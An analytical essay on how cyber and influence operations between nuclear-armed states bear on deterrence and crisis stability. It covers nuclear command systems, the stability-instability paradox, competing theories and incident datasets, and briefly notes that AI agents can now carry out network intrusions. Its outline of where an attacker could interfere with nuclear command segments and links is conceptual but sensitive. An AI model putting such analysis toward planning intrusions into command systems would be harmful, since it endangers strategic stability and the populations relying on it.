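# Cyber and information competition between nuclear powers, and what offensive AI does to strategic stability

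## Nuclear deterrence, crisis stability and cyber operations: the basic ideas

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Rivals among them mostly avoid open war with one another, but they hack each other's networks, sabotage equipment and spread propaganda. Specialists call this "competition below armed conflict", meaning hostile acts that states keep short of what either side would treat as war. Much of it is non-kinetic, meaning it uses cyber, electronic or information means instead of physical force. A cyber operation enters or disrupts another party's computer systems to spy, sabotage or prepare for either. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to shape what people in another country believe or do. One explanation for this pattern is the stability-instability paradox, the idea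 that a stable nuclear balance makes conflict at lower levels safer and so more likely.

Nuclear weapons also depend on computers and communication links, which a hacker might reach. AI agents (AI systems that carry out many steps toward a goal with little human direction) can now do part of the hacking. Whether this makes nuclear war more likely depends on how deterrence works and on what a hacker can realistically do to an arsenal.

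### Deterrence by retaliation

Deterrence by retaliation means preventing an attack by threatening to punish it. In the traditional account, as Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe it in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a would-be attacker holds back because it concludes that starting a nuclear war would do it more harm than good. The defender must be able to retaliate after an attack, and the attacker must believe that it can, but the defender does not need to be able to stop a missile.

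A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States get it mostly by spreading out and hiding their weapons, for example on submarines at sea and on missile launchers that move by road. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. Early in the Cold War, only nuclear weapons could plausibly do that job. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, pointed out that this had changed, at least in the view of potential US adversaries. They feared that precise conventional missiles could destroy their nuclear forces on the ground and that missile defences could then intercept the few missiles they still managed to launch. Cyber operations add another non-nuclear method. Military planners use the term "left of launch" for stopping a missile before anyone fires it, for example by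 sabotage or a cyber operation.

A state that worries about losing its missiles can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing once its sensors report an incoming attack and before the warheads land. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained that the United States built the ability to respond while under attack because it could lose most of its forces, their command system and even the president if it waited. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, noted that a leader may have only minutes to make such a decision. Trinkunas and Lin attribute much of this time pressure to missiles in fixed silos, whose positions an opponent knows. They suggest that a United States without silos could wait until nuclear strikes had verifiably hit, a policy they call launch under attack, though other writers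 use that phrase more loosely. Launch on warning also depends heavily on the sensors and computers being right.

### Crisis stability and strategic stability

Crisis stability exists when neither side in a crisis has a reason to use nuclear weapons first. Acton credits the American strategist Thomas Schelling with the first long treatment of the theory, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling argued that if each side's weapons can destroy some of the other's, striking first has advantages. Both sides know this, so each has a reason to strike first if it fears the other will.

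The decision whether to strike first can be simplified to one inequality. Let W be the damage a state expects if it waits and the opponent strikes first. Let S be the damage it expects if it strikes first and the opponent retaliates with whatever survives. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the opponent is about to strike. The expected damage is p × W from waiting and S from striking first, so striking first looks better only when p is greater than S/W. When both sides have a secure second strike, S is almost as large as W, and a leader would have to be nearly certain of an attack for pre-emption to make sense. If a first strike could cut the expected damage to 30 per cent of W, a p of just over 30 per cent would be enough. A state may lower its estimate of S if it thinks it has hacked its opponent's command system, and may raise its estimate of p if it finds an intruder in its own.

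Real leaders do not calculate like this, and Acton criticised Cold War modellers for concentrating on hardware because they could count it. Emotion, bad advice and misread signals are just as relevant. Acton also thought that a frightened state would be more likely to use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt an all-out disarming strike. Acton judged that only Russia had anything close to the means for such a strike against the United States. Schelling never claimed that fear of surprise attack starts wars by itself, but it can tip an already severe crisis into war.

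Strategic stability is crisis stability together with the absence of strong pressure to build up arsenals. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* gives the same two conditions and dates their rise to the US-Soviet arms talks of the later Cold War. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from the Russian research centre PIR Center, also uses them as its baseline. Governments use the term less carefully. Some mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states, or peaceful relations in general, and Acton found Russian usage especially hard to pin down. The narrow sense is the useful one for judging cyber operations because it isolates a state's confidence that it can still retaliate, which a hacked command system could change.

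Acton argued that both halves of the definition describe the same fear of attack over different lengths of time. A state that expects a nuclear attack within hours can fire its weapons, or it can raise the alert level of its forces, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister, Lin Biao, feared a Soviet strike. Over months, a state can move weapons. Early in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis, which partly prompted the decision to put missiles in Cuba. Over years, a state can build more weapons. So a threat to a command system could do harm even without a crisis, by pushing a state toward higher alert or a bigger arsenal.

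### Nuclear command systems and the "always/never" requirement

A nuclear command system consists of the people, sensors, computers and communications that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. Military writers call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, divide it into four segments, and a hacker would want something different from each:

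- Intelligence and early-warning sensors, in orbit and on the ground, look for missile launches. An attacker might blind them or make them report an attack that is not happening.
- Command hubs are where national leaders receive warnings and can order a launch. Here the aim might be to suppress a real order or to insert a false one.
- The nuclear forces are the bombers, land-based missiles and submarines that must receive an order and confirm that it is genuine. Sabotage could stop a missile from launching or spoil its guidance.
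- Communication networks tie the rest together by radio, satellite and cable. An attacker could listen to the traffic, corrupt it or cut it off.

This description is simplified. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, counted more than 100 separate command, control and communications systems in the Air Force alone, and many ordinary military networks feed into them.

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Measures that serve one of these demands tend to weaken the other. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, illustrates this with predelegation, which gives lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Predelegation shortens the response to an attack and protects against the loss of the leadership, but it removes layers of approval and so raises the risk of a weapon being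 used when the leadership doesn't want it. Strict central control makes unwanted use less likely, but gives an enemy a better chance of destroying the leadership or the weapons before any order gets through.

Since someone other than the president must eventually fire the weapon, Arceneaux asks when each state hands over the ability to do so. Some states could do it in peacetime. Others, among which Arceneaux includes Russia and North Korea, keep tight control until early in a crisis and then release it quickly. Arceneaux judges that China keeps control until late in a crisis, which lowers the risk of unwanted use but leaves its forces more exposed to a first strike. Early-crisis handover worries Arceneaux because it happens when each side is least sure what the other is doing, and an opponent may mistake it for preparation to attack.

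Hacking can undermine both demands. Lindsay (2019) points out in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that an intruder who cripples a command system undermines "always", while the glitches and confusion that an intrusion may cause undermine "never". A state might respond to the first danger by delegating launch authority in advance, and so make the second worse.

### Three routes to nuclear use

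*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) divides the ways a nuclear weapon might come to be used into deliberate escalation, inadvertent escalation and accident.

Deliberate escalation is nuclear use that a government chooses in order to win a war, avoid defeat or force an opponent to give way. For much of the Cold War, for example, the United States planned to use nuclear weapons if Soviet armies were about to overrun NATO forces in Europe.

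Inadvertent escalation starts in a conventional war that neither side meant to turn nuclear. For example, one state bombs a radar to protect its aircraft. The other state also relies on that radar to detect nuclear attack, so it concludes that a disarming strike has begun. This kind of escalation usually depends on entanglement, the use of the same sensors, communication links or weapons for both conventional and nuclear missions.

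An accident is nuclear use that no government chose, whether through a failed safety device or a misunderstood order. One nearly happened during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A bear at the fence of a Minnesota base set off alerts across the region, and an airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm for war. An officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

The categories blur when a hacker plants false data and a leader, believing it, orders a launch. Lindsay lists misread warnings separately from accidental launches, because a person still decides to launch. Schneider treats corrupted data mainly as a cause of accidental use, though other scholars she discusses put false warnings under inadvertent escalation. A false warning does not automatically lead to war. Lindsay notes that nuclear command systems have had hundreds if not thousands of false alarms,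 none of which ended in a launch, and leaves open whether this was due to luck or to reliable organisations.

### The stages of a cyber operation

A cyber operation has three stages: access, exploit and effect. Access means finding a path into the target, such as an infected email attachment, a compromised website or a memory stick that someone carries inside. An exploit is a working method, usually a piece of code, for using a flaw in a system to enter or disrupt it. The effect is what the attacker wants to achieve, and the code that produces it is called the payload. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* has much the same breakdown, and its examples of payloads include espionage and staying hidden in the system for later. The best-known case of sabotage is the Stuxnet malware, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. That operation began as reconnaissance and only later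 interfered with valves and rotors. A defender who finds an intruder at the reconnaissance stage often cannot tell what it is there to do.

The hard part of attacking a nuclear command system is gaining access. Schneider examines how an attacker could reach each type of communication link. To interfere with a radio link, an attacker must be within range and able to deal with the encryption. A cable requires physical contact, often on the opponent's own soil. Satellite ground stations are easier to find because many are fixed in place. Security therefore depends heavily on encryption, which is one reason for the interest in post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to resist attack by quantum computers. Lindsay adds that an attacker needs long reconnaissance, rehearsal, code written for the particular target, and some idea of how the opponent's operators will react to malfunctions. Few states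 could carry out an operation with all these requirements.

An exploit that works today may not work next month, because it depends on a flaw that the defender can fix. A defender who discovers the intrusion can try to find and repair the flaw, or disconnect the machine, but this takes time, so discovery does not always end an operation at once. The defender can also close the flaw unknowingly, through a routine update or new equipment. Lindsay expects this to happen on a larger scale in wartime, when militaries switch to reserve modes and damaged systems start to change. Smeets, in *A Matter of Time*, argues that the useful life of a cyberweapon varies with the type of flaw, the access, the payload, and the characteristics of the attacker and defender.

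Gartzke and Lindsay observe that a nuclear state can show its weapons to the world and lose little, because an opponent who knows about them still cannot count on intercepting every one. Showing them also makes the threat more believable. By contrast, a state that announced a specific way into its rival's command system would be telling the rival what to repair. Nuclear states do keep some secrets. Submarine crews hide their positions, and Israel has never officially acknowledged its arsenal. But an opponent can know that the submarines exist without being able to find them, and that knowledge is enough to deter, whereas an opponent who learns that an exploit exists can often begin to eliminate it.

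### What kinds of evidence exist

No public record exists of a cyberattack on a nuclear power's command system during a crisis. The United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and in Venezuela in January 2026, but neither country has nuclear weapons. The lack of a public record is limited evidence that no such attack has happened, because governments classify both their attacks and the weaknesses in their own systems. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) notes that researchers have no large database of such cases and lack the technical data to estimate how likely an attack would be to succeed. Information is scarcer outside the United States, and Chatham House's *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons* reports that very little is public about the other nuclear powers.

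Researchers rely on indirect evidence. Some reason from theory about what a rational government would do, and others compile records of past hacking and influence campaigns between states. Engineers and auditors assess command systems as far as secrecy allows. Wargames show how players running a fictional country react to a cyber threat in a crisis, but not how a president would. Military operations against missiles and air defences provide real cases, usually against weaker opponents. For AI, the evidence includes tests of how well models break into networks, findings about the encryption that protects communications, and forecasts of what later systems could do to an arsenal. Governments' declared policies and agreements mostly show what they want rivals to believe they would do.

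## Theories of why nuclear-armed rivals compete through cyber and information operations

Scholars disagree about how much nuclear weapons explain rivals' preference for hacking and propaganda over open war. Nuclear weapons are central to the stability-instability paradox, but other theories explain the preference by the design of computer networks, the habits of intelligence services or the effects of trade. Most of these imply that rivals would hack each other even if nobody had nuclear weapons.

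### The stability-instability paradox

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder explained the paradox in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". In the 1950s the United States had threatened massive nuclear retaliation against Soviet aggression. The threat became hard to believe once the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind, because no American president would risk losing cities over a small provocation. Snyder concluded that the Soviets could still engage in "a range of minor ventures" with impunity (quoted in Krepon, *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*). Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, later wrote the best-known version of the idea, that the more stable the balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes "at lower levels of violence".

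If nuclear war were impossible, though, two nuclear states would be as free to fight large conventional wars as states were before 1945, yet they have rarely fought each other directly. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, explains why. The threat of retaliation discourages a deliberate nuclear strike, and the risk of unintended nuclear escalation, for example through a faulty warning or a soldier who misreads a map, discourages conventional war. The paradox therefore depends on this risk rising with the amount of fighting. A small provocation carries little risk compared with a long war, which pushes rivals towards low-level competition.

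The paradox does not fit every rivalry. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, pointed out that Pakistan or its proxies had attacked Indian territory while India, which has the stronger army, mostly held back. If both sides thought nuclear war very unlikely, India would feel free to use its army and Pakistan would have to be careful. Kapur concluded that the danger of escalation emboldens Pakistan because it restrains India and brings in outside powers. A weak state might therefore hack a stronger one because it thinks its opponent fears escalation, rather than because both feel safe.

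### From proxy wars to hacking

Lindsay and Gartzke (2016) argue in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* that when deterrence blocks one route, a challenger has a reason to "design around" it. In 1940 the Royal Navy stood in the way of a German invasion of Britain, so Germany tried to defeat the Royal Air Force to expose the navy, and later turned to submarines. Cyberspace adds another way around deterrence. Their examples are Stuxnet, with which the United States tried to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme without starting a war, and Russia's attempt to influence the 2016 US presidential election without an open confrontation. They attribute the variety of small threats that the United States now faces partly to successful deterrence of bigger ones.

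In another work, quoted in Leach's *Nuclear Stability-Cyber Instability*, Lindsay and Gartzke acknowledge that states hold back in cyberspace for slightly different reasons than they do with nuclear weapons. In cyberspace, governments want to keep their networks connected and avoid military retaliation, whereas nuclear states fear annihilation. The outcome is similar in both cases, with very few of the most dangerous attacks and "a great deal of provocative friction".

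*North Korea and the Sony Hack* (Haggard and Lindsay, 2015) examines the November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about killing the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. Hackers wiped the company's computers, leaked its emails and films in instalments, and then made veiled threats against cinemas. Major chains refused to show the film, and Sony suspended the release on 17 December. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea and President Obama promised a proportional response. In January the United States imposed sanctions that Haggard and Lindsay call largely symbolic. Sony released the film after all. The hackers had already gone quiet, possibly because they feared retaliation.

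Haggard and Lindsay see the hack as an extension into cyberspace of the provocations North Korea had practised for decades on the Korean peninsula, where it chose acts that hurt but did not justify a war. Hacking suited North Korea because South Korea is one of the most connected countries in the world, while North Korea had only 1,024 internet addresses to attack in return. But the case is weak evidence about nuclear weapons in particular, because Haggard and Lindsay attribute the peace on the peninsula largely to American and South Korean conventional strength and to the North Korean artillery within range of Seoul. Hacking also added to North Korea's options without replacing the others, which included deadly force. In 2010, North Korea sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 people, and shelled an island.

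A state that wants to stay below the threshold for retaliation also has to know where that threshold is. Maass (2025) argues that governments can learn from international norms, many of them written into law, which acts will probably bring military retaliation. The threshold is less clear for hacking than for invasion, and Haggard and Lindsay think governments can shift it by changing how explicit they are about what they will punish. North Korea seems to have misjudged it when it threatened violence against cinemas and tried to stop Americans from seeing a film. The US government had responded to earlier hacks of companies with ordinary criminal investigations.

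### Why hack instead of fighting a small battle?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a border clash would gain a government 10 but have a 2 per cent chance of growing into a war that would lose it 1,000. The expected loss from war is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20, so the clash would leave the government 10 worse off on average. Breaking into the rival's networks would gain it only 2, but the chance of the same war is 0.01 per cent, which makes the expected loss 0.1. The government therefore chooses the intrusion, which leaves it 1.9 better off on average.

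If the nuclear balance becomes more stable and the clash's risk falls to 0.5 per cent, its expected loss drops to 5 and its net gain rises to 5, which is more than the intrusion gains. With these numbers, greater stability gives the government a reason to prefer shooting to hacking once the clash's risk falls below about 0.8 per cent, though it could also do both. So the paradox predicts more low-level conflict of some kind, but it does not explain why states so often choose hacking over limited fighting.

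Schram's model gives another reason to doubt that hacking is always the better choice. In the model, fighting leads to a nuclear exchange at a constant rate n and ends conventionally at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)), where p is the defender's chance of winning and α is a constant that sets the pace. An even contest therefore lasts longest. The chance that the conflict ends in a nuclear exchange is n divided by the sum of the two rates. If that chance is 2 per cent in an even contest, it falls to 0.5 per cent when one side is about 93 per cent likely to win. So a state that can win quickly runs less nuclear risk by fighting than one that would get stuck in a long fight. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 forcefully and why India acted decisively in Kashmir in 2019.

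Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *The Shadow of Deterrence*, treat hacking as a second-best option. A challenger that fears a strong response limits itself to milder methods, even if harsher ones would work better. Their companion essay on the website E-IR compares Russian actions in three neighbouring countries. Estonia, a NATO member since 2004, suffered a wave of attacks that overloaded its websites when it moved a Soviet-era statue in 2007. Georgia had only a loose promise of NATO membership in 2008, and Russia invaded it openly. Ukraine in 2014 fell in between. Crimea mattered a great deal to Moscow, yet Russia used more force in Georgia, so the essay attributes the difference to the likelihood of a NATO response rather than to how much Russia valued each target. The group found the same pattern in a dataset of 82 Russian interventions.

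Three cases leave room for other explanations. Russia had no obvious reason to invade Estonia over a statue, and hackers attacked Georgian websites in 2008 while Russian tanks were invading the country. But the theory has an uncomfortable implication, which Gannon and colleagues described before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. If a country gets better at defeating hackers and covert fighters but no better at deterring an army, its opponent may decide to send the army. In the border-clash example, if the defender makes the intrusion worthless, the clash is the only option left that might benefit the attacker.

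Hu (2025), a US Army officer, is more hopeful. In *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence*, Hu argues that hacking has replaced minor physical conflict between nuclear states and will become the preferred form of conflict because it kills few people. But limited fighting still occurs, as when India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes in May 2025.

### Explanations that depend less on nuclear weapons

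In *Cyberspace and Instability*, Chesney, Shires and Smeets (2023) report an academic consensus that states conduct cyber operations mainly below the threshold of armed conflict. Scholars agree much less about why.

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that this competition follows from the structure of the internet. Rivals are in constant contact because they share the same network, and software always contains flaws that someone can use. A state that only defends will gradually lose ground because its rivals will keep finding ways in. States therefore keep probing, fixing their own weaknesses and exploiting those of others. Most of the time they are taking what they can reach, such as designs, data or a foothold, rather than trying to coerce an opponent, and the small gains add up. In the border-clash example, doing nothing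 now has a negative value instead of zero, and the government can hack many times. Three intrusions would together gain 5.7, more than the safer version of the clash.

Cyber persistence theory predicts that activity will stay steady in calm and tense years alike, and that threats of punishment will do little to reduce it. If hacking rose and fell with political disputes, as Haggard and Lindsay think North Korea's did after 2008, that would count against the theory. American behaviour is not an independent test, because Goldman led the team that wrote US Cyber Command's 2018 strategic vision, which rests on much the same ideas.

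The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that most of this activity is espionage by new means. In what he calls an intelligence contest, states collect secrets, try to weaken each other's morale and alliances, sabotage equipment now and then, and prepare sources for a future war, all of which they did before computers. His theory predicts that intruders will often hold back from doing damage, because it would reveal their access, and that victims will respond as they do to spies, with expulsions, prosecutions and better security rather than military force. The United States responded this way in May 2014, when it indicted five Chinese military officers for economic espionage. The Sony hack fits the theory less well, since the attackers announced themselves with a neon skeleton on the company's screens.

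In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer treats hacking as a form of subversion, which means secretly turning an opponent's own systems against it. Maschmeyer argues that subversion is hard to make fast, powerful and controllable at the same time, and that improving one of these usually worsens another. Hackers need time to study a system and avoid detection. If they hurry, they may achieve little or lose control of what they release. The NotPetya malware, which several Western governments blamed on the Russian military, started in Ukraine in 2017 and spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

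Maschmeyer's theory predicts that hacking will stay at a low level even where nobody deters it, because hackers cannot easily achieve more. States that need a decisive result will then turn to force. Gannon and colleagues, writing about Ukraine for the website Lawfare, likewise judged that Russia's covert methods were often ineffective. But they also thought Russia would have done more to Estonia if NATO had not deterred it, whereas Maschmeyer's theory implies that hacking alone would not have achieved much more there.

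Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* argues that economic dependence on a rival discourages attacks on it, alongside threats of punishment, strong defences and norms. China would hurt itself by crippling the American economy because it trades with the United States and owns American assets. Nye calls this "entanglement", a term unrelated here to radars that serve both conventional and nuclear missions. The account explains the absence of very destructive attacks better than it explains the constant small ones. It predicts that a rival with few economic ties will take more risks. North Korea's behaviour is consistent with this, but is weak evidence for it because North Korea takes risks in most areas. The account also implies that a government that cuts trade with a rival loses some of its protection against attack.

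Erik Gartzke, in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), doubted that hacking could replace military power. A cyberattack can switch something off for a while, but the victim will repair it, so the attacker gains little unless it uses the interruption for something else, such as moving troops. Hacking therefore complements other kinds of power, and it helps strong states more than weak ones. The Georgian case of 2008 fits this view better than the Estonian one. If Gartzke is right, the cyber operations with lasting political results will be the ones that accompany force or economic pressure, and a weak state will not overturn the balance of power with hackers alone. His view is in some tension with the idea of "designing around" deterrence, in which hacking is a way to avoid using force, though both can be true of the same country at different times.

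These theories overlap, and a single intrusion can fit several of them. Unlike the others, the stability-instability paradox predicts that rivals who both have nuclear weapons will have more low-level conflict than otherwise similar rivals who do not. Leach and others have tried to test this with datasets of cyber incidents.

### Influence operations

Influence operations fit some of these theories better than others. They do not require access to a protected computer, since anyone can post on social media and audiences help spread the story. Rovner's contest includes them, because spies have always tried to weaken a rival's morale and alliances. Cyber persistence theory fits them less neatly because it begins with flaws in software, though small gains in public opinion might add up in a similar way. Trade probably restrains influence operations less than it restrains sabotage, since a rumour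 does not usually damage the economy of the country that spread it.

Under the stability-instability paradox, cyber and information operations should flourish because they kill nobody directly and governments can deny them. Gannon and colleagues found that Russia shifted towards cyberattacks and election interference in countries where it faced a stronger deterrent. But in Crimea in 2014, propaganda accompanied force. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (Hersman 2020) describes how Russian-backed media and social media accounts targeted Russian speakers there before the referendum, while Russian special forces intimidated people. This is closer to Gartzke's view that such operations complement force.

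The effects of influence operations are hard to judge. In the four weeks after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik published 138 contradictory narratives, according to a King's College London study. Western countries still expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats. Hersman thinks the stories left lasting doubts among the public and notes that several EU governments were reluctant to criticise Russia, but those governments may have had other reasons.

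### The wormhole objection

The paradox assumes that low-level conflict stays low-level. Rebecca Hersman, an American nuclear policy specialist, doubts that it still does. Cold War strategists often pictured escalation as a ladder, and Herman Kahn's had 44 rungs. Hersman instead compares it to a wormhole, through which propaganda or hacking can lead to a nuclear crisis without the steps in between. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly left each other's home territory alone and fought through third parties elsewhere. Online operations reach people inside the rival's country, and the trolls and activists who spread the material are hard to control.

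Hersman suggests several ways this could go wrong. A forged video might convince leaders to act before anyone exposes it. Leaders who know a story is false might still face public pressure to respond to it. A mass of conflicting reports might slow a decision down. A campaign might persuade citizens that the nuclear command system or the president can't be trusted, without anyone hacking the system. A leader might fear "political decapitation", the loss of the ability to govern, and treat it as a strategic attack. Hersman also discusses sensors that serve both conventional and nuclear missions, and regional nuclear powers that take risks because they expect a larger country to rescue them.

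Her main case is the February 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. After a bombing in Kashmir killed 40 Indian paramilitaries, false stories spread on WhatsApp, including a claim that an opposition politician had offered money to the bomber's family. India bombed a site in Pakistan, Pakistan retaliated, and the two air forces fought. India said it had shot down a Pakistani F-16, but US officials told a reporter that none was missing. Both governments could claim victory to their publics.

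Hersman's argument disputes the 0.01 per cent risk assigned to the intrusion in the border-clash example. An intrusion worth 2 stops being worthwhile at a risk of 0.2 per cent, which is 20 times higher but still small, and the two risks are hard to tell apart from experience. Even if all incidents were alike and independent, about 1,500 would have to pass without a war to give 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 0.2 per cent, and about 30,000 to give the same confidence that it was below 0.01 per cent. Few recorded incidents happened during a crisis between nuclear powers, the situation that worries Hersman most.

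Still, rivals have hacked each other for decades and have usually answered with something equally mild or with nothing. A leader would also have to decide to use nuclear weapons, and one whose forces are safe has no good reason to do so over propaganda. The danger from shared sensors is real, but it mostly arises once a conventional war has begun, so it is a better argument against border clashes than against hacking. In the 2019 crisis, confusion over who had won may have made it easier for both sides to stop. Hersman accepts this possibility but calls such a peace borrowed time.

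Jervis later argued with Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that the effect of cyber operations depends on the situation. In fairly calm times they can release pressure by giving a government a way to act short of violence. In a severe crisis they can provoke a military response or reward the side that moves first. On this view, the paradox describes ordinary years, while Hersman's account describes more dangerous ones. But the same operation can span both. A state may plant malware or set up false accounts in a quiet year, and an opponent who finds them during a crisis may not be able to tell when they were put there or why.

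## What the record of cyber and influence operations between states shows

Past incidents provide a partial test of the rival theories. The theories differ, for example, on whether nuclear-armed rivals hack each other more than other rivals do, and on whether hacking follows political disputes or continues regardless. Political scientists have counted the known incidents between states, and governments and security companies have described some intrusions in detail.

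### Counting incidents between rivals

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness built the best-known dataset of hacking between rival states. They searched public reports for incidents between states with a history of hostility and rated each one for severity. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014) lists 111 incidents between 2001 and 2011. Only 20 of the 126 rival pairs had hacked each other, and most of the incidents were mild. Valeriano, Maness and Benjamin Jensen extended the list to 192 incidents in *Cyber Strategy* (2018) and judged that only 11 had won a political concession. A later version runs to 2020 and has a little over 400 incidents.

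A secret operation enters the dataset only if someone discovers and discloses it, which can take years. In August 2026 US officials exposed a Chinese hacking group that they call QTFY, which had been active since 2018, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. The dataset therefore undercounts incidents by an unknown amount, and it also misses secret retaliation. The absence of armed retaliation is a firmer finding, because a government can't easily hide an air strike. But by the calculation used for the border-clash example, 400 incidents without armed retaliation show only that the risk of it is below about 0.7 per cent per incident.

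Leach used the 192 incidents to test whether nuclear weapons affect an incident's severity, which was scored on a scale that in practice ran from 1 to 5. In the simplest regression, incidents between two nuclear-armed states were 0.34 points more severe than the rest. This result became only marginally significant once Leach controlled for shared borders and existing rivalry. A third version added three variables: whether only one of the two states had nuclear weapons, whether the hacking state had them, and whether both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Leach used to pick out the five established nuclear powers. The coefficient for a nuclear pair then became negative, at −0.918.

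The reversal is smaller than it looks. The hacking state in a nuclear pair always has nuclear weapons, so the coefficient for having them (+0.574) must be added to the coefficient for nuclear pairs, which gives −0.344. If both states are established powers, adding a further 0.550 gives +0.206. If the treaty variable works as Leach intended, an incident between the United States and Russia would be about a fifth of a point more severe than one between two states without nuclear weapons, and one between India and Pakistan would be about a third of a point less severe. The model explains less than 8 per cent of the variation in severity. Leach concluded that the stability-instability paradox extends to hacking, but only among the most advanced nuclear states.

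A bigger problem is that the paradox is about how often rivals clash, while Leach measured how severe the clashes were. The data leave out pairs that never hacked each other. Two nuclear rivals that hacked each other constantly but mildly would support the paradox while lowering the average severity. Leach acknowledged using severity as a substitute because there were too few incidents to model their frequency. Studies of ordinary military conflict do include pairs that never clashed, but they disagree about the paradox. Robert Rauchhaus found support for it in 2009. In 2015, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller used different methods and found that nuclear pairs were not significantly more prone to low-level conflict than other pairs. So there is no solid statistical evidence that nuclear weapons make rivals hack each other more.

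In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov tested whether hacking changes the course of a war. They compared the timing of more than 1,800 cyberattacks from the conflict in Ukraine between 2013 and 2016 with daily reports of fighting. If hacking helped on the battlefield, one side's cyberattacks should have been followed by changes in what the other side's troops did. They found little or no effect, and the hackers also had trouble reacting to events on the ground. Data from Syria gave a similar result. Most of the attacks were crude, such as flooding a website with traffic, so the study provides little evidence about carefully prepared operations by a major power. The findings are consistent with Maschmeyer's argument that hackers struggle to be fast and effective at once.

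### Why armed retaliation has been rare

The American cyber strategy scholars Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan think cyber operations are poor tools for both coercion and escalation. In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), they write that for a coercive threat to work, the victim must understand what the attacker wants, believe the attacker can do harm, and trust that complying will stop the harm. Hackers struggle to prove they can do harm without revealing their access to the victim's systems.

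Their later article, *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), argues that a government that wants to retaliate in a sudden crisis may not have prepared access to a suitable target. Even if it has, the effect may be small or uncertain, and the government may prefer to save the access for later. Few military responses suit an attack on computers, and a state that bombs another in response to a power cut looks like the aggressor.

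Healey and Jervis accept most of this in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*. Their main example is June 2019, when Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people and let the military disrupt Iranian computers instead. Iran did not respond with violence. The example shows a government choosing hacking to avoid bombing, but it is weaker evidence of how a state would react to a highly damaging cyberattack. The closest thing to armed retaliation for hacking on the public record is Israel's May 2019 bombing of a Gaza building that it said housed Hamas hackers. Hamas is not a state, and the two sides were already exchanging fire that weekend.

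Healey and Jervis worry that states' restraint in hacking may have come from the period rather than from the technology. Hacking between states developed after 1991, when the major powers were not close to war with each other. Healey and Jervis also think that hacking is getting more aggressive. The central US military cyber force grew from about 25 people in 1998 to 900 in 2011 and 6,200 in 2018. In 2008 Chinese hackers got into both American presidential campaigns and kept what they found to themselves. In 2016 Russian hackers used similar methods and published the emails.

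One objection is that everything involving computers grew over those decades, but Healey and Jervis reply that technically similar attacks became bolder, as the email example shows. That is fair, though the escalation they describe stayed inside computer networks. Their argument is stronger for a severe crisis, for which there is hardly any data. If both sides think war is coming, each has a reason to use its best access early, before the other side closes it. Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, doubts, much as Gartzke does, that an early attack would bring lasting gain, and expects the victim to respond, perhaps with its armed forces.

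Wars since 2020 have tested only part of this. The United States used cyber operations at the opening of its strikes on Iran in February 2026, which fits the prediction of early use, but it had already decided to bomb. *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield* (Williams, 2026) reports that Iranian-linked hackers then disrupted the network of Stryker, an American medical device company. But a war with Iran can't show how two nuclear powers would behave. The datasets also stop before AI agents could break into networks with little human help. If access becomes quick and easy, some of the limits that Borghard and Lonergan describe will weaken, and the past record will be a poorer guide to future behavior.

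### Volt Typhoon: access held for a crisis

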